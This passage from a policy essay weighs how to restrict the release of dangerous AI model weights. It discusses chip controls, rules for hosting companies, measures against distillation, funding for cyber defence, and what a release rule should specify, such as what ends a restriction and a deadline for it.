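Gomes accepts part of the reply, that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to restriction without a supervised alternative. Fable 5 was such an alternative to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's tiers of access for security teams are another. A developer that restricts a model can reduce displacement considerably by offering honest users something nearly as good.

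### Acting on chips, hosting, distillation and defence

Governments can also respond to leaky release rules by regulating something other than model release. This makes sense if they can still control the thing they regulate after the weights are public, and if controlling it affects the people likely to cause harm.

*Chip controls* act before a rival has a model to publish. In the invented close race, halving the rival's chance lowers the total from 64% to 46%, far more than perfect security does. For a developer far ahead, better security helps more. But Moonshot built K3 despite American chip controls. According to Truth on the Market, the White House alleges that the company used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. If so, the controls could be evaded, though only with some effort. Chip controls also only delay rivals, because training a model to a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

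Gomes would put the controls inside the chips, which could then record large training runs and prove that their owner followed agreed rules. This could work across borders, but older chips without the feature would stay in use for years. A government that could throttle chips remotely could also use that power against critics or competitors. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any throttling, which would help if rival governments could agree on which parties to include.

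Rules for companies that host models cover most use of a model as large as K3, but they miss models that can run on a laptop, and these may be enough for some harms.

Despite their quarrel, Amodei and the signatories of the industry letter both want targeted legal and commercial measures against illicit copying through *distillation*, and the letter warns against treating distillation in general as theft. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it, so stopping it should lengthen the American lead.

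*Defence* is the only one of these measures that helps whether the model in circulation is the same one, an equal one or a weaker one, because a patched flaw stays patched whoever has the weights. It is also the measure most obviously short of people. Abbasi suggests that repair by human teams may be near its limit and recommends automating it, which is also what Qualys sells. Organisations closed more flaws than ever in 2025 but still fell behind, because the number they had to close grew faster. This supports Abbasi's diagnosis more than the recommendation to automate.

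Release rules are still necessary because defenders need time to catch up. Chip controls and action against distillation lengthen a lead, but this is of little use if the leading developer then publishes its model weights or lets them leak.

### What a release rule would need to say

A rule should state what will end the restriction. OpenAI never said what finding would have kept GPT-2 private. For a model that is dangerous because it can attack software, the obvious measure is the share of reported serious flaws that maintainers have patched. The rule also needs a deadline. At the pace of mid-2026, open-source maintainers would take nearly four years to patch the flaws Anthropic had already reported, and the restriction would stop protecting anything long before then.

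The rule should also define what counts as an equivalent model. A hosted rival model with working safeguards is a reason to review a restriction, and a downloadable model that can do the same dangerous task is a reason to end it. Matching scores on general benchmarks should not be a reason for either. Decisions to publish weights need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with other models, because otherwise each rival's release will loosen the rule further.

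A Just Security essay recommends deciding access model by model, with independent oversight, instead of country by country. Most models would stay open to everyone, and only the riskiest would be restricted to vetted researchers, who would receive every part of the model, including the weights. The LLaMA leak is a reason not to hand over the weights, because it happened after Meta shared them with approved researchers. Researchers who need to alter a dangerous model could do most of their work on the developer's servers, where the developer can revoke a careless or dishonest researcher's access without leaving them a copy of the weights.
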